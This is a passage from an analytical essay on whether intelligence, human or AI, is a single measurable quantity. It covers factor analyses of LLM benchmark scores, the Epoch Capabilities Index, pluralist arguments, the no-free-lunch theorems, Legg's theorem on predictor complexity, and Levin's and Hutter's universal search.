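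In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when it also had a text description that added no new information. Eleven people averaged 0.90 over all versions of the task, but unlike the models, they had no record of their past moves.

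The three tests combined correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which supports a broad common factor. But scores on pattern-completion picture puzzles barely correlated with that average (0.09). Both figures are imprecise because they come from ten models at most. Still, the low correlation for picture puzzles suggests that the general factor is strong partly because the usual benchmarks are similar, since they mostly use text.

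The largest study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), covered 4,395 models. Its 19 tests all came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and included detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns also found a dominant factor, but argues that it largely reflects the size of the language model. When the analysis included the number of parameters, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better for its complexity.

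Model size, measured in parameters, probably doesn't fully explain why test scores correlate. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlates at 0.54 with parameter count. Even if every test correlated that strongly with parameter count, removing its linear effect would only reduce the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.62. However, parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model was trained on.

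The number of factors also depends partly on what the analyst wants from them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as "language understanding" and "reasoning" into narrower skills that behave differently across tasks and models. One of these skills is understanding long documents.

### The reported fall of the general factor

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 major models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks. In this subset, scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible, accounted for 90% of the variance.

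The figure isn't directly comparable with the 66% and 75% above. Principal component analysis treats all variation as potentially shared, whereas factor analysis separates out the variation in each test that isn't shared with the others. If five tests all correlated at 0.5, a single factor would account for 50% of the variance and the first principal component for 60%.

Krakauer then used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, to compare periods.

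| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes this to developers first following the same recipe of larger models and more data, then diverging as some concentrated on step-by-step reasoning, tools or programming. This is plausible, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test it. When he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce that figure more often. The result from the last period therefore can't show whether the general factor has weakened, or even whether those four models have one.

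The evidence for the earlier decline is slightly stronger. On the five-benchmark set, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each. Neither period had a statistically reliable second factor. The benchmarks may also have contributed to the fall. As models approach full marks on the older ones, their scores bunch together, which can weaken correlations even if the models still differ in the same general way.

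### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can support

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single factor instead of testing for one. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On the paper's scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For a benchmark with $D_b = 2$ and $\alpha_b = 2$, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

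The paper fits these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some models were tested on both older and newer benchmarks, and their scores make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper sets the scale's zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

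The resulting number helps track progress over many years, since any single benchmark is too hard for the early models or too easy for the later ones. It also predicts a measure outside the collection, the research organisation METR's estimate of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. The number accounts for 85% of the variation in these estimates (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark.

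That success doesn't show that capability is a single quantity, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption is "of course not the case". According to the formula, a more capable model should do better on every benchmark than a less capable one, but real models don't follow this rule exactly. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse. The index averages over such differences, with weights that depend on which benchmarks and scores Epoch has collected.

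A large gap on the index is therefore good evidence that one model is better than another at most tasks that benchmarks cover, but a small gap between models from different developers does little to predict which will be better at a particular job.

### Common cause or common trend

People in a psychologist's sample are more or less independent of one another, but language models are not. They train on overlapping text from the internet. Their developers pay attention to the same benchmarks and try to make each new model better than the last at nearly everything. A general improvement over time can produce a positive correlation between two abilities that have nothing to do with each other, as in this invented example with two models a year:

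| Year | First model: poetry, chemistry | Second model: poetry, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 40 | 40, 30 |
| 2 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 |
| 3 | 70, 80 | 80, 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at poetry is worse at chemistry. But across all six models the two scores correlate at 0.83, because both rise over time.

In the real data, the trend over time explains part of the general factor but not all of it. Release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. When he removed a straight-line time trend from each one, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations stayed positive, unlike in the invented example, so models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to score above it on the others.

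Removing the trend still leaves other shared influences. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones usually do better on most tests. Training on more or better text can also improve a model at many things at once. Size and training text are common causes of higher scores, but they aren't capacities for thinking. A larger network might become better at poetry through one set of internal changes and better at chemistry through another. Size would then produce a strong general factor even if no single capacity connected the two abilities.

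One way to test for such a capacity is to compare models of the same age and size that were trained on the same amount of text but differ in other ways. If their scores on dissimilar benchmarks still correlate strongly, neither the trend nor scale can explain the correlation. But the differences between models this similar may be too small to measure.

It would be more informative to train a model further on competition mathematics, for instance, and then test it on spatial puzzles, reading and planning. If training improves one underlying capacity, scores on all of these should rise, with the largest gains on the tests with the highest loadings. If scores rise only on tests that use similar steps of reasoning, Thomson's overlap is the better explanation. If only mathematics improves, the abilities have probably risen together because developers keep working on all of them.

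## Intelligence as many abilities with no common scale

If test scores rise together only because developers keep working on everything, there may be no single capacity for the scores to measure. Pluralists think intelligence in general is a collection of abilities, with no neutral rule for combining them into one number.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach this conclusion from a definition much like Legg and Hutter's. Their argument goes like this:

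1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. A system can be very good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at another, and there are enormously many kinds of both.
3. Nobody has a definitive way to sort goals and environments into kinds, or to decide how much each kind should count.
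4. Any overall score therefore depends on arbitrary choices. For every formula that assigns a system a level of intelligence, there is another, about as plausible, that assigns it a very different one.

The sorting in step 3 matters as much as the weighting. Treating all tasks equally isn't neutral, because the result depends on how finely the designer has divided them. Suppose a test has one language task and one navigation task, with equal weights. If the designer splits the language task into reading, writing and translation and again weights every task equally, language rises from half of the total to three-quarters.

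Legg and Hutter tried to avoid such choices by weighting environments according to program length, but the ranking then depended on which reference machine was used. This supports step 3, although the failure of one rule doesn't prove that every rule must fail.

Step 4 is weaker, because an arbitrary choice of formula doesn't always make the resulting ranking arbitrary. No neutral formula combines a city's population and area into one "size", but Tokyo is bigger than Oxford on any sensible formula. How often intelligence rankings hold across formulas in this way depends on how independently the abilities vary, which is an empirical question.

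### Ants, nutcrackers and Gardner's intelligences

Pluralists draw some of their evidence from animals. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how desert ants find their way home across ground with almost no landmarks. The ant uses *path integration*, which means keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled. After stretches of length $d_i$ in directions $\theta_i$, the way home is

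$$-\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i).$$

An ant can find its way back to the nest by keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has walked. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. The ant doesn't need a map or a memory of the route. This method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are a better guide. It also wouldn't help Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides seeds in thousands of places and has an extraordinary memory for locations.

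Some pluralists even deny that ants and people solve the same problem. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, these pluralists regard "path planning" as a category that human observers impose on the ant, which merely follows chemical gradients. That description doesn't fit the ants discussed above, which calculate a direction much as a ship's navigator works out a position from speed, heading and time. We can therefore compare very different systems on at least some problems, in this case by measuring how close to home each one ends up. The animals do show that a system can be excellent at one problem and have no way of solving another.

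The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that human abilities are also largely separate from one another. He distinguished seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite him for the claim that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly.

The positive manifold contradicts that claim, and in Spearman's data it extended even to musical pitch. A defender of Gardner can fairly reply that most mental tests use words, numbers or diagrams and hardly touch bodily skill or the understanding of other people. This limits the evidence, but it doesn't show that those abilities are independent.

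Chilson and Schwitzgebel could give up the claim without weakening their argument much. *g* typically accounts for no more than half of the variance in people's scores, so ranking people by one number would still discard at least half of it. They also point out that a correlation found in one species needn't hold in anything else. Gardner writes on his blog that language models replicate linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence well, and he would probably add musical intelligence. A machine that was strong in these but had no bodily skill would not fit the correlation found in people, however strong that correlation is.

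### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it works, and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) describes current systems as solving difficult mathematics problems and writing sophisticated code while still making basic logical errors. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI could overtake us in many areas without ever having a humanlike set of abilities.

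Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Changes to a picture that people can't see can make a usually reliable classifier mislabel it. Critics have taken these errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

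They conclude that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on one test, such as an IQ test, is enough to show whether a system has broad ability. The point about IQ tests is sound, because the correlations found in people may not hold for a machine.

The point about failures doesn't depend on pluralism. Someone who believes in a single scale can also accept that a highly intelligent system sometimes makes mistakes, as clever people do. But at some point failures must count as evidence against broad abilities, for example when they are frequent or spread over many kinds of task. Otherwise nobody could test the claim that a system has such abilities.

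Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two are built differently. But the difference in construction isn't enough to support this. A pocket calculator is built very differently from a brain, and it outperforms us at all the arithmetic it can do.

### Drexler's pool of resources

The engineer Eric Drexler objects instead that people picture an advanced AI as a single being. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, written around early 2024, he separates learning from doing. We call children intelligent for how quickly they learn and adults for what they can do. Someone with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, may still be an expert. Learning and doing normally go together in people, but AI developers can train a model, test it and only then put it to work. They can also run millions of copies and combine models with different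 skills. Drexler therefore calls the state of the art "a pool of resources, not a thing".

Learning and doing are still largely separate in current models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lists continual learning among the field's unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide. Pluralists can therefore cite learning and doing as another pair of abilities that a single score has to combine.

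But a pool of resources can have a common scale. Electricity comes from many power stations, but we measure all of it in kilowatt-hours. Drexler's claim is about how people organise AI, so it doesn't settle whether one number can measure AI.

He accepts in a footnote that powerful agents are possible, but thinks they add little, because other arrangements are as capable and easier to manage. Companies have since put a lot of work into agents that carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and make decisions. He may still be right about the alternatives, but his essay now describes the industry less accurately.

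### Whether human generality is an illusion

LeCun applies the pluralist argument to people. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his claim that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His example is chess, which people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to search many lines of play. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he adds that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess, and that evolution gave us only the abilities that helped our species survive.

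Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks this is approximately true of human brains and large AI models. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

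Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite time, memory and attention mean it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A simple count supports them. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 40 yes-or-no facts needs an answer for each of the $2^{40}$ combinations of facts, or about 1.1 trillion. Storing an arbitrary rule therefore takes about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. A memory ten bits smaller can hold at most one in 1,024 of the possible rules. With 60 facts, an arbitrary rule would need about 144 million gigabytes.

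But nearly all of these rules are patternless tables that nobody has any reason to learn, and the same count applies to every finite machine. The count shows that people aren't universal, which Hassabis had already accepted. Chess is a better example for LeCun, because it has plenty of structure and a cheap computer still plays it better than people do.

Hassabis's claim is also too strong if taken literally. By Putnam's argument, every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. If a brain or an AI model is such a predictor, it can't learn everything computable, even with more time. A Turing machine can, however, carry out any procedure it is given, and so can a person with enough paper and patience. A comment on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* makes the more modest claim that people can learn "anything not everything".

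Part of the dispute is about the word "general". The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. LeCun objects to calling that range general, but he told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Another comment on the forum post calls it odd that LeCun denies AGI yet predicts this. The two claims are consistent, because a machine could match or beat people in every human domain even if the human range is narrow. Nobody would need a common scale to show that it had.

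### Aiming for fast adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They define this as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because a definition based on performance would require testers to check an ever-growing list of skills.

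They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because resources are limited. An AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each job worse than a specialist would. AlphaFold made its large gains in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that one task. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at them if they compete for its capacity.

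Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that joint training can help when tasks share an underlying structure, and that a broad system might match a specialist by containing specialised parts. These concessions are large because a system made of specialised parts could still do everything its users wanted. Whether narrow systems do better than broad ones then depends on how much the tasks have in common and what it takes to keep the parts together.

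The proposal also needs a task weighting to decide which tasks beyond the human ones are useful, though not to establish that a system exceeds humans at every human task. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined utility or task importance, and they regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. The two are hard to separate because learning speed is a single number only for a single task. Here are two invented systems that each learn two tasks.

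| System | Hours to learn task 1 | Hours to learn task 2 | Average hours per task | Average learning rate (tasks per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

Even with both tasks weighted equally, Y is faster if we average the hours and X is faster if we average the rates. Measuring learning speed also favours systems whose developers built in part of the solution. Chollet's formula handles this by counting such priors.

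### Whether pluralism empties the word

Oldenburg and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets an organism succeed in its own environment, then every surviving species has it, and calling a species intelligent is uninformative. They suggest that pluralists could instead use properties such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, or how innovative it is compared with others. But this gives up on the concept of intelligence, since a bacterium, for example, can be more dangerous to people than a leopard without being more intelligent.

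Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition avoids most of the problem because it requires goals and the use of information. Moss has little of either, so its long survival does not make it very intelligent. The definition does allow very simple systems a small amount of intelligence, but the word "intelligence" is still useful if some systems can have more than others, just as "mass" is useful even though every object has mass. The charge that the word is empty therefore works only against pluralists who refuse to compare systems at all.

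Chilson and Schwitzgebel do make some. They accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". People don't dominate a chess machine, since it wins at chess, so this judgement allows for some exceptions. We can calculate how much weight the exceptions would need to reverse a ranking. Suppose one system leads by $a$ points on most tasks and trails by $b$ points on the rest, which carry a share $w$ of the total weight. It still comes out ahead if

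$$w < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If a system leads by 50 points on most abilities and trails by 50 on the exceptions, it falls behind overall only when the exceptions carry more than half of the total weight. On those figures, someone would have to care more about chess than about everything else combined to rank the chess machine above a person. If the system leads by only 5 points and trails by 45, it falls behind when the exceptions carry more than 10% of the weight.

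This helps make sense of how Soares and Yudkowsky can claim, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that intelligence isn't a scalar but a large gap between minds is still possible. Chimpanzees climb better than humans, but climbing would need an implausibly large weight to put them ahead overall. A similar gap between machines and humans is therefore coherent without a common scale. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that greater intelligence may not always bring more power, but point out that AI doesn't share all the limitations of biological brains. Whether such a gap will open depends on what engineers can build.

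### What profiles of abilities could show

A profile lists a system's score on each ability. If several systems' profiles have the same shape and differ only in height, a single number can rank them all. If the profiles cross, the ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems. The systems had broadly similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses but differed in level, and Google's two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were among the strongest abilities. Planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

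Summarising these systems with one number would lose fairly little information. Pluralists can accept that, because systems built and trained in similar ways should have similar strengths. The weak result for object permanence looks like strange intelligence, since human infants acquire this understanding early. To confirm that, researchers would need to measure people and machines on the same scale for each ability.

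*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes scales of this kind. Each level of an ability would correspond to the proportion of people who succeed on questions at that level. A system might then match the top tenth of people in language and the bottom tenth in planning, and the gap would show how far it departs from the typical human pattern. Such scales still wouldn't determine how much weight to give language relative to planning.

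Other data show that one model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a 2025 analysis in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first corresponded roughly to overall capability. The second reflected a pattern common among Claude models of strength in coding but weakness in vision and mathematics.

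Such differences can affect research conclusions. *Frontier Lag*, which audits how academic papers represent AI capabilities, checked its findings on two alternative capability scales. Two findings kept the same direction on both scales. A third held on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers, but not on an index that combines benchmarks.

The most informative test would rank people, other animals, robots and language models on tasks chosen by specialists in each. If the ranking barely changed when the tasks were weighted very differently, pluralism would have little practical importance, even if the units of the score were arbitrary. If small changes in the weights often reversed the ranking, a single score would be a poor guide to performance on tasks it didn't include.

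Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will keep some advantages needs a different test. Researchers could keep a list of the tasks that people do better than any one machine, and check each new system against it. If one machine eventually matched or beat people at every recorded task, there might still be no scale for measuring how far ahead it was.

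## Whether a general algorithm for intelligence exists

A machine that beat people at every task on such a list might be a bundle of separate programs, one for chess, one for folding laundry and so on, or it might run a single procedure that had learned them all. Leonid Levin, a founder of computational complexity theory, thinks people are evidence that such a procedure is possible. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he observes that insects solve hard problems very efficiently, but human brains also solve problems that our ancestors never met. He concludes that we must have some fairly universal methods.

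Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can learn everything. This doesn't settle whether a general algorithm for intelligence exists, because nobody needs an algorithm that learns everything, but people often quote the proofs as though it did.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems in 1996, for learning from examples. He and William Macready extended them to search in 1997. Roughly, if we average over all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

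Suppose, for example, that a source has produced the bits 0, 0 and we want to predict the next two. We treat the four possible continuations as equally likely. The table gives the number of correct predictions for three simple rules.

| Next two bits | Repeat the last bit | Reverse the last bit | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
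| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each rule gets half its predictions right on average. A cleverer rule would do no better, even using the two bits already seen, because at every step the next bit matches the prediction in exactly half of the remaining continuations.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a similar case with three predictions, which gives eight possible histories and 128 possible predictors. Every predictor makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. The predictors therefore all have the same distribution of mistakes across histories, not just the same average.

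Suppose we are searching for the lowest point of an unknown function and can test one point at a time. Averaged over all functions, a method that heads downhill finds low points no sooner than one that heads uphill. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists choosing from the same learning methods. One picks the method that did best on held-out data, which is standard practice, and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

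Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world. His main point concerns where an algorithm's success comes from. If $P(f)$ is the probability that the world poses problem $f$, then algorithm $A$ has an expected performance of

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\text{performance}(A, f).$$

The theorem shows that every algorithm has the same total performance when problems are not weighted by their probability. One algorithm can therefore outperform another on average only by doing better on the problems that are more likely to occur.

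### A bias towards simplicity

The obvious reply is that the world isn't a uniform draw from all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that assuming a uniform draw amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next case remains fifty-fifty however many examples we have seen. They think Wolpert must justify that assumption.

They also give a weaker theorem that doesn't need it. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. Many standard methods avoid this problem by also taking a set of hypotheses that somebody has chosen, and mathematicians can prove that these methods do well relative to that choice. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that such proofs give no absolute justification for the choice itself. A general algorithm would need to have a good choice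 built in or find one without an expert's help.

Wolpert replies that the world being non-uniform isn't enough to justify choosing any particular algorithm. In the example above, sources that repeat themselves might be more common, but sources that alternate might just as well be. Someone who wants a general algorithm has to say which bias works well in the world.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a bias towards simplicity helps when learning from real data. A uniform average over all possible datasets covers almost entirely patternless data, because a typical string has no description much shorter than itself. Real datasets do have patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables, most of the labels shrank well below the size that randomly assigned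 labels would need.

They then tested whether a network's bias towards simple patterns holds outside the domain it was built for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on these images. The network predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

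Another experiment tested GPT-3 on sequences of numbers generated by short arithmetic formulas. For example, multiplying each position $i$ by $i + 2$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complex, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would.

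These experiments show that one bias can be useful in several unrelated domains. Wolpert would call this bias an assumption about which problems occur in the world, and he notes that such assumptions are consistent with his theorems. Goldblum and colleagues can accept that, because their evidence for the assumption is empirical. They reject the common inference from the theorems that every problem needs its own specially designed learner.

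They also argue that a program could choose between learners without an expert. They calculate that if it picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error rate on new examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-out ones. Wolpert objects that guarantees like this hold the unknown problem fixed and average over possible datasets, whereas a user has one dataset and doesn't know the problem. The calculation also assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the held-out ones. Most engineers accept this until the source changes, but a sceptic about learning would question it.

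A more practical limit, which Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge, is that transformers fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure because they do a fixed amount of computing for each input. A particular network can therefore be unable to learn a pattern that has a very short description. A bias towards simplicity helps only if patterns that are simple for the network are also simple in the world.

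Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready's theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. The objection is fair, but the theorem gives no reason to think that specialists must outperform generalists on tasks that share a structure.

### Simple problems that are hard to search

A simplicity bias helps much less with search than with prediction. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) weighted each function $f$ in proportion to $2^{-K(f)}$ instead of uniformly, much as Solomonoff induction does. They proved that some search methods then do better than others, provided there are enough points to search. But the advantage is small, because many simple functions are hard to search.

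If one of a million boxes contains a prize, the number of the winning box is enough to describe the whole arrangement, and it takes about 20 bits. Yet opening an empty box gives no clue about which of the others holds the prize, so any method needs about 500,000 attempts on average. The arrangement is also very easy to predict, since the guess "empty" is right for every box but one.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, even with the simplicity weights, the expected number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of points. They caution that the constant of proportionality in their proof is of the order of $2^{-100}$ for a search method with a 100-bit description, so one method could still be far faster than another in practice. But a general algorithm for intelligence would have to search as well as predict, and simplicity alone won't make it good at searching.

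### Legg's theorem

By Putnam's argument, every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. Shane Legg worked out how complex that sequence has to be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and allows it unlimited data, time and memory. As in Putnam's construction, each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor, $p$, expects, so $p$ gets every bit wrong. But a program for the sequence, $\omega$, needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its output, so

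$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of those few lines. Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$. It can't learn $\omega$, so $\omega$ must have a complexity greater than $n$. It follows that

$$K(p) > n - c.$$

For example, if the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the extra lines take 50 bits, it will fail to learn some sequence with a complexity of 1,050 bits or less. A predictor that could learn every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits would itself need about a million bits. Legg also shows that predictors of roughly the necessary length exist. His construction runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and has built into it the number of these programs that produce output forever. That number takes about $n$ bits to write down, and no general procedure can compute it.

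The theorem rules out a short general learning algorithm only if it must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A short program can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition will eventually predict any repeating string, even if the repeated part is a billion random bits long, because it gets those bits from the data.

The theorem also measures a predictor's complexity when it starts on the sequence. The program that trains a language model is fairly short, but the trained model also contains information from its training text, which no short program could have produced. An engineer can therefore create a very complex predictor, say one with a complexity of a million bits, by writing a short program and training it on text.

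Legg's own results weaken the threat further. The sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first $n$ symbols can be produced by some program in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. For the first 100 symbols, the limit is about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. We are unlikely to come across a sequence that takes more steps than that to compute.

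The short predictor is useless too, because after 100 symbols it runs every program of up to 100 bits for $2^{101}$ steps each, or about $10^{60}$ steps in total. The obstacle to having a general predictor is therefore time rather than length.

Legg also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that, in any consistent system of axioms, there is a limit on $n$ beyond which no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, even though such predictors exist. If proofs were available for every $n$, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one for a very large $n$, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, contradicting the main theorem, which requires the predictor to be complex. Legg estimates that the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable systems of axioms.

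He infers that, at some point, the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. Engineers have developed language models that way, though the theorem is hardly the reason. The theorem rules out only proofs of a very strong guarantee, so it is still possible to build a general learner and collect good evidence that it works.

### Universal search and its constants

If time is the obstacle, we might look for an algorithm that is as fast as possible at everything. In a sense, two such algorithms already exist. Levin found one in the early 1970s for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number.

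*Algorithmic Information Theory*, Hutter's short guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms for the same problem. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed and stop when either one finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as the faster algorithm would have taken alone. Levin's method does this with every possible program at once. A program of length $\ell$ gets a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time, and the method checks each answer that comes out. If some program of length $\ell$ can solve the problem in time $t$, including the time for checking, Levin's method will solve it in at most

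$$2^{\ell} \times t.$$

The factor $2^{\ell}$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists who ignore constant factors call the method optimal. But if the best program is only 100 bits long and takes one second, the bound is $2^{100}$ seconds, or about 40,000 billion billion years.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the factor to 5 and also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible mathematical proofs for ones that show that a program meets the specification within some time limit. It spends another 10% working out which of these programs has the lowest limit for the case at hand, and 80% running the one with the lowest limit found so far. If there is an undiscovered way to multiply large tables of numbers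 much faster than any known method, and someone could prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough tables.

But finding the proof adds a fixed delay of at least $40 \times 2^{\ell + 1}$ steps, where $\ell$ is the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof, which would fit into two lines of text, would delay the answer by more than $10^{300}$ steps. *The New AI* concedes that a multiplicative constant like Levin's and an additive one like Hutter's may both make universal search infeasible in practice.

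The idea has led to useful methods. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the example of a program that can search a tree of possibilities either by following one branch to the end or by exploring all the branches level by level. The wrong choice can make the search take 10,000 times as long, while running both in parallel takes at most twice as long as the better choice alone. This works well because there are only two candidates.

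Levin doubts that the constants must always be huge. He asks whether a hard search problem, such as colouring a map-like network with three colours, has an algorithm that no rival could beat by a factor of ten on infinitely many cases. Nobody knows the answer. In his own method, every wasted bit in a program's description doubles the time, so a fast version would need a language in which useful programs are extremely short. He suspects, though he calls it "just a feeling", that brains have something like it, because they evolved for jumping around in trees and yet can prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

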